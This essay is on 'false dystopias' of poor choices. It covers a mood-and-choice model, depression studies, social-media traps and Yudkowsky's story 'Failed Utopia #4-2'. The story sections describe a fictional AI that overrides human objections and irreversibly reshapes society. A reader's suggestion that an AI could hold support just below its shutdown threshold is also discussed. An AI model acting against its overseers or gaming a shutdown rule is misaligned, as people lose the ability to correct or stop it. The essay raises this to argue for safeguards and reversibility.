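Researchers could separate the three influences with a game whose difficulty is hard to judge exactly. In the first session, each player would play and rate many levels so the researchers could estimate their favourite. In the second, everyone would turn a dial before each round to show how hard they wanted it.

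For half the players the dial would set the difficulty, and for the other half it would do nothing. Within each half, the researchers would tell some players that the dial worked and others that the computer set the difficulty and only recorded their wishes. They would also vary how well the levels suited the players. Some working dials would cover levels around the player's favourite, while others would offer only levels that were too hard. Each player whose dial did nothing would be matched with a player whose dial worked, and would get levels as far from their own favourite as the other player's levels were from theirs. This avoids the problem with the puzzle experiments, because it matches people on how well the game suits them instead of giving them the same game.

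The table shows invented enjoyment scores for one possible result, averaged over good and poor fit.

| | Told that the dial works | Told that the computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dial works | 70 | 64 |
| Dial does nothing | 69 | 63 |

Here, believing the dial works adds 6 points, while having a working one adds only 1. The researchers could measure the effect of fit by comparing players whose levels were close to their favourites with those whose levels were too hard. With 60 people in each of the eight groups, each of these comparisons would have 240 people on either side, enough to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations nearly four times in five. They should also ask players how much control they felt they had, in case nobody believed the dead dials worked.

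Afterwards, they would tell all the players whether their dial had worked. Everyone could then play another session with a dead dial and equally suitable levels, or give up part of their payment for a working dial. If players who had enjoyed the session with a dead dial still paid for a working one, this would show that they wanted something from choosing that their enjoyment scores had not captured.

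## What a false dystopia of poor choices would look like

In the false dystopia that the critic in Armstrong's thread feared, bad choices would make people miserable, and the misery would make them choose even worse. This would be harder to escape than a badly set dial, because a player who has a dull session can set the dial differently next time.

### How mistakes could turn into a collapse

People already take jobs they hate or move to towns where they know nobody, and some become miserable. But an unhappy person can still make a good decision and recover. These scattered mistakes would lead to a lasting collapse only if unhappiness made good decisions less likely.

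A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Each person's well-being, w, runs from 0 to 10. A good choice adds 1 and a bad choice subtracts 1. Suppose everyone chooses well 60 per cent of the time, however they feel. They gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per choice on average. A woman who drops from 5 to 2 after three bad choices can expect to get back to 5 after about 15 more choices.

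Now suppose that the chance of choosing well is w/10, so that misery makes choices worse. The expected change from each choice is

w/10 − (1 − w/10) = w/5 − 1

The average change per choice is zero at 5, which is a tipping point. People above 5 tend to rise and people below it tend to sink. The woman at 2 now has only a 20 per cent chance of choosing well, and loses 0.6 points per choice on average.

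If advice adds 0.2 to everyone's chance of choosing well, the expected change becomes w/5 − 0.6 and the tipping point falls to 3. If people instead choose better when they are miserable, so that the chance is 1 − w/10, the expected change is 1 − w/5 and everyone drifts back towards 5.

| How mood affects choices | Expected change at 2 | At 5 | At 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no effect (60% good choices) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
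| Misery makes them worse | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Misery makes them worse, but advice helps | −0.2 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Misery makes them better | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

When misery makes choices worse and nobody gets advice, luck can separate people who start out equal. Someone who starts at 5 is as likely to end up at 0 as at 10. Even someone who starts at 6 has about a one in four chance of ending up at 0. Such a world would contain both very happy and very miserable people, and some of the miserable ones would just have made their mistakes early.

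People would also become more miserable if they chose badly more than half the time regardless of mood. That would be easier to fix, because advice that raised everyone's chance of choosing well above half would help the most miserable people as much as anyone else. When misery makes choices worse, the same advice can help someone whose mood is at 4 recover while someone at 2 keeps getting more miserable.

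### Whether a low mood leads to worse choices

The best-known evidence suggests that a low mood leads people to choose activities that cheer them up. In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2016) analysed reports from over 28,000 people who were prompted by phone at random times to record what they were doing and rate how they felt from 0 to 100. People who felt bad were more likely to be playing sport, chatting or out in nature a few hours later, which tended to lift their mood, while those who felt good were more likely to go on to housework or their jobs, which tended to lower it.

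For example, someone whose mood was 10 on a Sunday morning had a 4.3 per cent chance of walking in nature that afternoon, compared with 2.1 per cent for someone whose mood was 90. The happier person was more likely to clean the flat (5.6 per cent, compared with 4.4). This resembles the model's last row, but a choice that lifts someone's mood for an afternoon isn't always a good one. People also turned to drinking when they felt bad, and it cheered them up.

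The analysis may also have exaggerated this pattern, because it adjusted for how people felt at the later time. Suppose two men both rate their mood 60 in the evening, but one had rated it 30 at noon and the other 60. Something cheered up the first man, and it may well have been sport. So among people who feel equally good in the evening, those who were unhappy at noon will tend to have done more sport, even if their unhappiness did not lead them to choose it.

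Smaller studies have found less sign of a correction. In *Relations Between Mood and Daily Activities* (2023), Pichardo and Mausbach spent two weeks following 50 people who were caring for a relative or friend. Enjoyable activities predicted a better mood the next day, but mood did not predict how many activities people did the next day or how much they enjoyed them. In *Temporal associations between objectively measured physical activity and depressive symptoms* (2022), mood predicted later physical activity only among people with more symptoms of depression, and only for half an hour. An ordinary bad mood may therefore have little effect on what people choose next, as in the first row of the table, and none of these studies suggests that it starts a downward spiral.

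### Depression and choice

Such a spiral is more likely in depression. In *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression in 2 Large Population Samples* (2020), Taquet and others measured how strongly people's choice of activities steadied their mood. People with a high average mood scored 0.96 and those with a low average mood scored 0.63. In a separate sample of about 30,000 people from low- and middle-income countries, those who had never been depressed scored 0.68 and those with a history of depression scored 0.03. In simulations, people with low scores had longer depressive episodes, and 11.8 per cent of them had an episode each year, compared with 3.8 per cent of those with higher scores.

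A score of 0.03 suggests that people with a history of depression lack the usual correction, not that their choices make them feel worse. A score clearly below zero would suggest a downward spiral. The margin of error runs from −0.26 to 0.24, so the study does not rule out a mild one.

Citing this study, the University of Oxford warned that people lose some of their natural ability to regulate their mood when they cannot freely choose their activities, as in a lockdown. This counts against the critic. A machine that planned everyone's days could also weaken that ability unless it noticed when someone was low and changed the plan.

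Other experiments have tested whether depressed people prefer things that make them sad. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram et al., 2015), 61 students saw 30 pictures and chose whether to see each one again. On average, depressed students chose to see 5.4 of the 10 sad pictures again, and the others chose 3.6. Both groups chose nearly all the happy ones. When 65 other students chose one piece of music to hear in full, 62 per cent of the depressed students picked a sad piece, compared with 24 per cent of the rest. How sad the students felt at the time did not explain why the depressed ones more often preferred sad music to happy music.

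In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* (2019), Yoon, Verona and colleagues repeated the music experiment with 76 women and got a similar result. They also asked the women for their reasons. Of the 21 depressed women who chose sad music, 13 said it was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three gave reasons to do with negative feelings. Overall, the depressed women felt happier and less sad after hearing the music they had chosen than before the experiment. So their choice may have been a good one that only looked bad from outside, and a machine that replaced their sad music with something cheerful could have made things worse.

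But calmness does not explain everything. Given a choice between calm sad music and calm happy music, the depressed women chose the sad piece 43 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. A speculative essay on the SSC Podcast (2024) rejects the women's explanation, arguing that other studies found that sad music makes depressed people feel worse and happy music makes them feel better. Yoon's music experiment cannot settle this, because nobody assigned happy music to the women who chose sad music.

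Depressed people may also do less to hold on to good feelings. PsyPost's *Depressed individuals tend to avoid experiencing positive emotions, study finds* (2024) describes later work by Millgram and others, in which depressed students were more likely than other students to distract themselves from pleasant emotions in daily life.

If misery makes people's choices worse, it could do so by making them worse at predicting what they will enjoy or by stopping them from acting on good predictions. Sahni and McCabe (2025), in *Anticipation and Motivation as Predictors of Leisure and Social Enjoyment and Engagement*, found more evidence for the second explanation. They had 80 people aged 16 to 25 report seven times a day for six days on what they were doing, what they expected to do next and how much they thought they would enjoy it. How much people looked forward to company predicted how much they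 enjoyed it about as well in those with severe symptoms of depression as in those with few symptoms.

But among people with severe symptoms, looking forward to company did not reliably predict whether they then spent time with others, although it did among people with few symptoms. The same was true of leisure in general. However, when Sahni and McCabe considered only cases where the expected and later leisure activities matched, people with severe symptoms were more likely to do the activity if they had looked forward to it. The difference between the groups could be smaller than it looks, because only 22 participants had few symptoms and the estimates for the two groups were imprecise enough to overlap. A difference would fit with the reports cited in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* (2023) that people with depression are less willing to make an effort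 for a reward.

If depressed people often know what they would enjoy but don't do it, a machine could help without overruling them. It could remind a woman on Tuesday evening that she had expected to enjoy choir practice, and offer to call a taxi. In the model, this would raise her chance of choosing well. Reminders would not help someone who was wrong about what they would enjoy or who could not enjoy anything, so some people would need treatment as well.

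### Phones, and a trap without mistakes

Some habits reinforce themselves even if they don't make people miserable. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users, and paid some of them to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. Those who were paid cut their use by 39 per cent during that time, and still used the apps less for weeks afterwards. This suggests that using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

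Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave other participants a tool for setting their own time limits. These people cut their use of the apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, although nobody paid them to. The researchers estimated that lapses of self-control account for 31 per cent of social media use, which supports the critic's view that people often act against their own wishes. But many participants recognised the problem and used a simple tool to reduce it, so they were not trapped in poor choices.

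People can also get stuck without making any mistakes. For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. TikTok users wanted about $59 on average to leave while other students stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone to leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10.

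| A TikTok user's situation | Value to the user, compared with everyone staying |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays | $0 |
| Only this user leaves | −$59 |
| Everyone leaves | +$28 |

Each student is right to stay as long as the others do, since leaving alone would cost them $59. But the average user would be better off if everybody left. Better forecasts would not help, because these students may already know exactly what they would enjoy. An adviser who considered only one student at a time would tell each of them to stay.

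A machine that dealt with all the students could do better by asking each one privately whether they would leave if most of their friends did, and closing the accounts only if enough of them agreed. No student would risk leaving alone, and nobody would have to overrule anyone. Students who wanted to stay might still lose friends to talk to on the platform.

### When the machine makes the mistake

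Yudkowsky imagined the opposite danger in his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009). Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell on Mars, younger and healthier than before. An artificial intelligence tells him that its maker asked it to make people happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with human minds. The AI has concluded that men and women cannot make each other as happy as partners designed for the purpose could, so it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created new companions for both.

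Stephen was happily married and has a daughter. He tells the AI that he does not want this, and it replies that it already knew every argument he would make. It also knows how people would have wished it to be programmed, but says "I was not programmed to care". Its maker had accepted the critic's point that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, and disastrously concluded that he could leave their objections out of the list of precautions.

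One of the precautions does stop the AI, which shuts down once 90 per cent of humanity wants it dead. The figure is 89.8 per cent when the AI talks to Stephen, and the AI disappears moments later, but its changes remain. Mars has no industry, so the men will have to rebuild science and technology before they can travel, which the AI expects to take decades.

Some readers thought the new world did not sound so bad. One liked the idea of a long, difficult quest to reunite the two halves of humanity. The AI predicts that people will be considerably happier starting about a week later, and if it is right, a hedonist may have to accept the result.

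### Noticing the failure and undoing it

A false dystopia would be hard to notice but possible to reverse, whereas the people in Yudkowsky's story notice the failure almost at once but cannot reverse it. Individuals in a false dystopia would know they were miserable, but each might blame their own bad luck or bad character. Only someone who compared many lives would see that misery was making choices worse. People could then recover, because the world would still have everything it needed to make them happy. They could also try a remedy on a few volunteers first, and the happier inhabitants would be there to help. In Yudkowsky's story, nobody is left living the old life for comparison after the AI separates the men and women.

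The students' trap is harder to see from outside because heavy use looks like satisfaction. Bursztyn and his colleagues found it by asking students how much they would pay for everyone to leave.

The worst case would be a machine with the wrong aim that could also alter people's minds. Stephen can object only because the AI has not altered his. One reader of the story suggested wishing for a future that one would not regret wishing for. Another replied that the genie could grant this by removing the capacity for regret. People surveyed after that would have no complaints, and nobody would want to undo the change.

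### Safeguards

Armstrong tried to design a world that avoids both failures. In *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*, he describes this as writing a utopia "on hard mode", because the world has no hidden flaws or enemies and must be a good place even with internet trolls and fanatics in it. He wants people to be able to become whatever they like, eventually and after many challenges if necessary. He also wants them to gain the wisdom that comes from hardship without "the intolerable pain and anxiety". The accompanying story describes a society called the Adventure, whose constitution promises that people can become what they desire if they take the time and effort. It also says they will receive orders for the moral good of all, which they are free to ignore.

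Taking time, like a cooling-off period, can guard against the moment of weakness in *Devil's Offers*. It is much less useful against a false dystopia, because a person who has been miserable for years will probably still be miserable after a ten-day wait. A delay could also have helped against Stephen's AI, but only if people had been able to reject its plan during that time, since the AI already knew they would object.

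A scene in Armstrong's story shows why people also need to be able to reverse their decisions. Grant, a man newly revived from the dead, demands full control over his own mind. His granddaughter warns him that this is extremely dangerous, then gives it to him. He starts by making himself more cautious, which seems sensible. He then thinks of more things that could go wrong, so he decides that a little more caution would be wise. Grant isn't miserable, but each change affects the judgement he uses to decide on the next, as misery does in the critic's scenario. He would probably confirm every change after a waiting period, so his edits would need to expire and let his original self decide.

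Reversibility is even more important when the machine makes the decision. The shutdown rule in "Failed Utopia #4-2" removes the AI but keeps its changes. A better rule would also have made the AI put everyone back, and would have applied long before 90 per cent of people wanted it dead. One reader asked why a clever AI had not avoided triggering the rule. Another suggested that it might follow the rule without caring whether it was triggered. An AI that did care could try to keep the figure at 89 per cent forever, so even a lower threshold would work only if the AI didn't try to get around it.

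The critic's scenario best suits a world that prevents anyone's well-being from falling below a certain level. In the version of the model where misery makes choices worse, a bad choice at that level leaves the person where they are, so they can keep trying until good luck takes them back to the tipping point at 5.

| Lowest level allowed | Average number of choices needed to get from there to 5 |
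|---|---|
| 1 | 328 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 2.5 |

A floor at 1 would prevent the worst suffering but leave many people stuck for a very long time, while a floor at 3 would let most people recover fairly soon. The numbers come from the invented model, but a floor too far below the tipping point would do little to break any spiral of this kind.

The floor would not have protected Stephen for long, because the AI expected him to be happier than before within about a week. It would not help the students either, since they are not especially miserable. Some people would not want it. The painter in Armstrong's earlier story keeps his safety level at zero even after losing all his work twice. A floor that allowed short periods of grief but not years of despair would leave more room for lives like his.

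Somebody would also have to measure misery to enforce the floor. If a machine measured it by people's mood, it could keep their scores above the floor by drugging them. Armstrong's story includes a sweet called "Happiness" that produces overwhelming joy, then wears off without leaving any craving. Grant can remember the joy and doesn't mind living without it. A machine might reasonably offer such a sweet to someone too miserable to get out of bed, as long as it then helped them find something they wanted to get up for.
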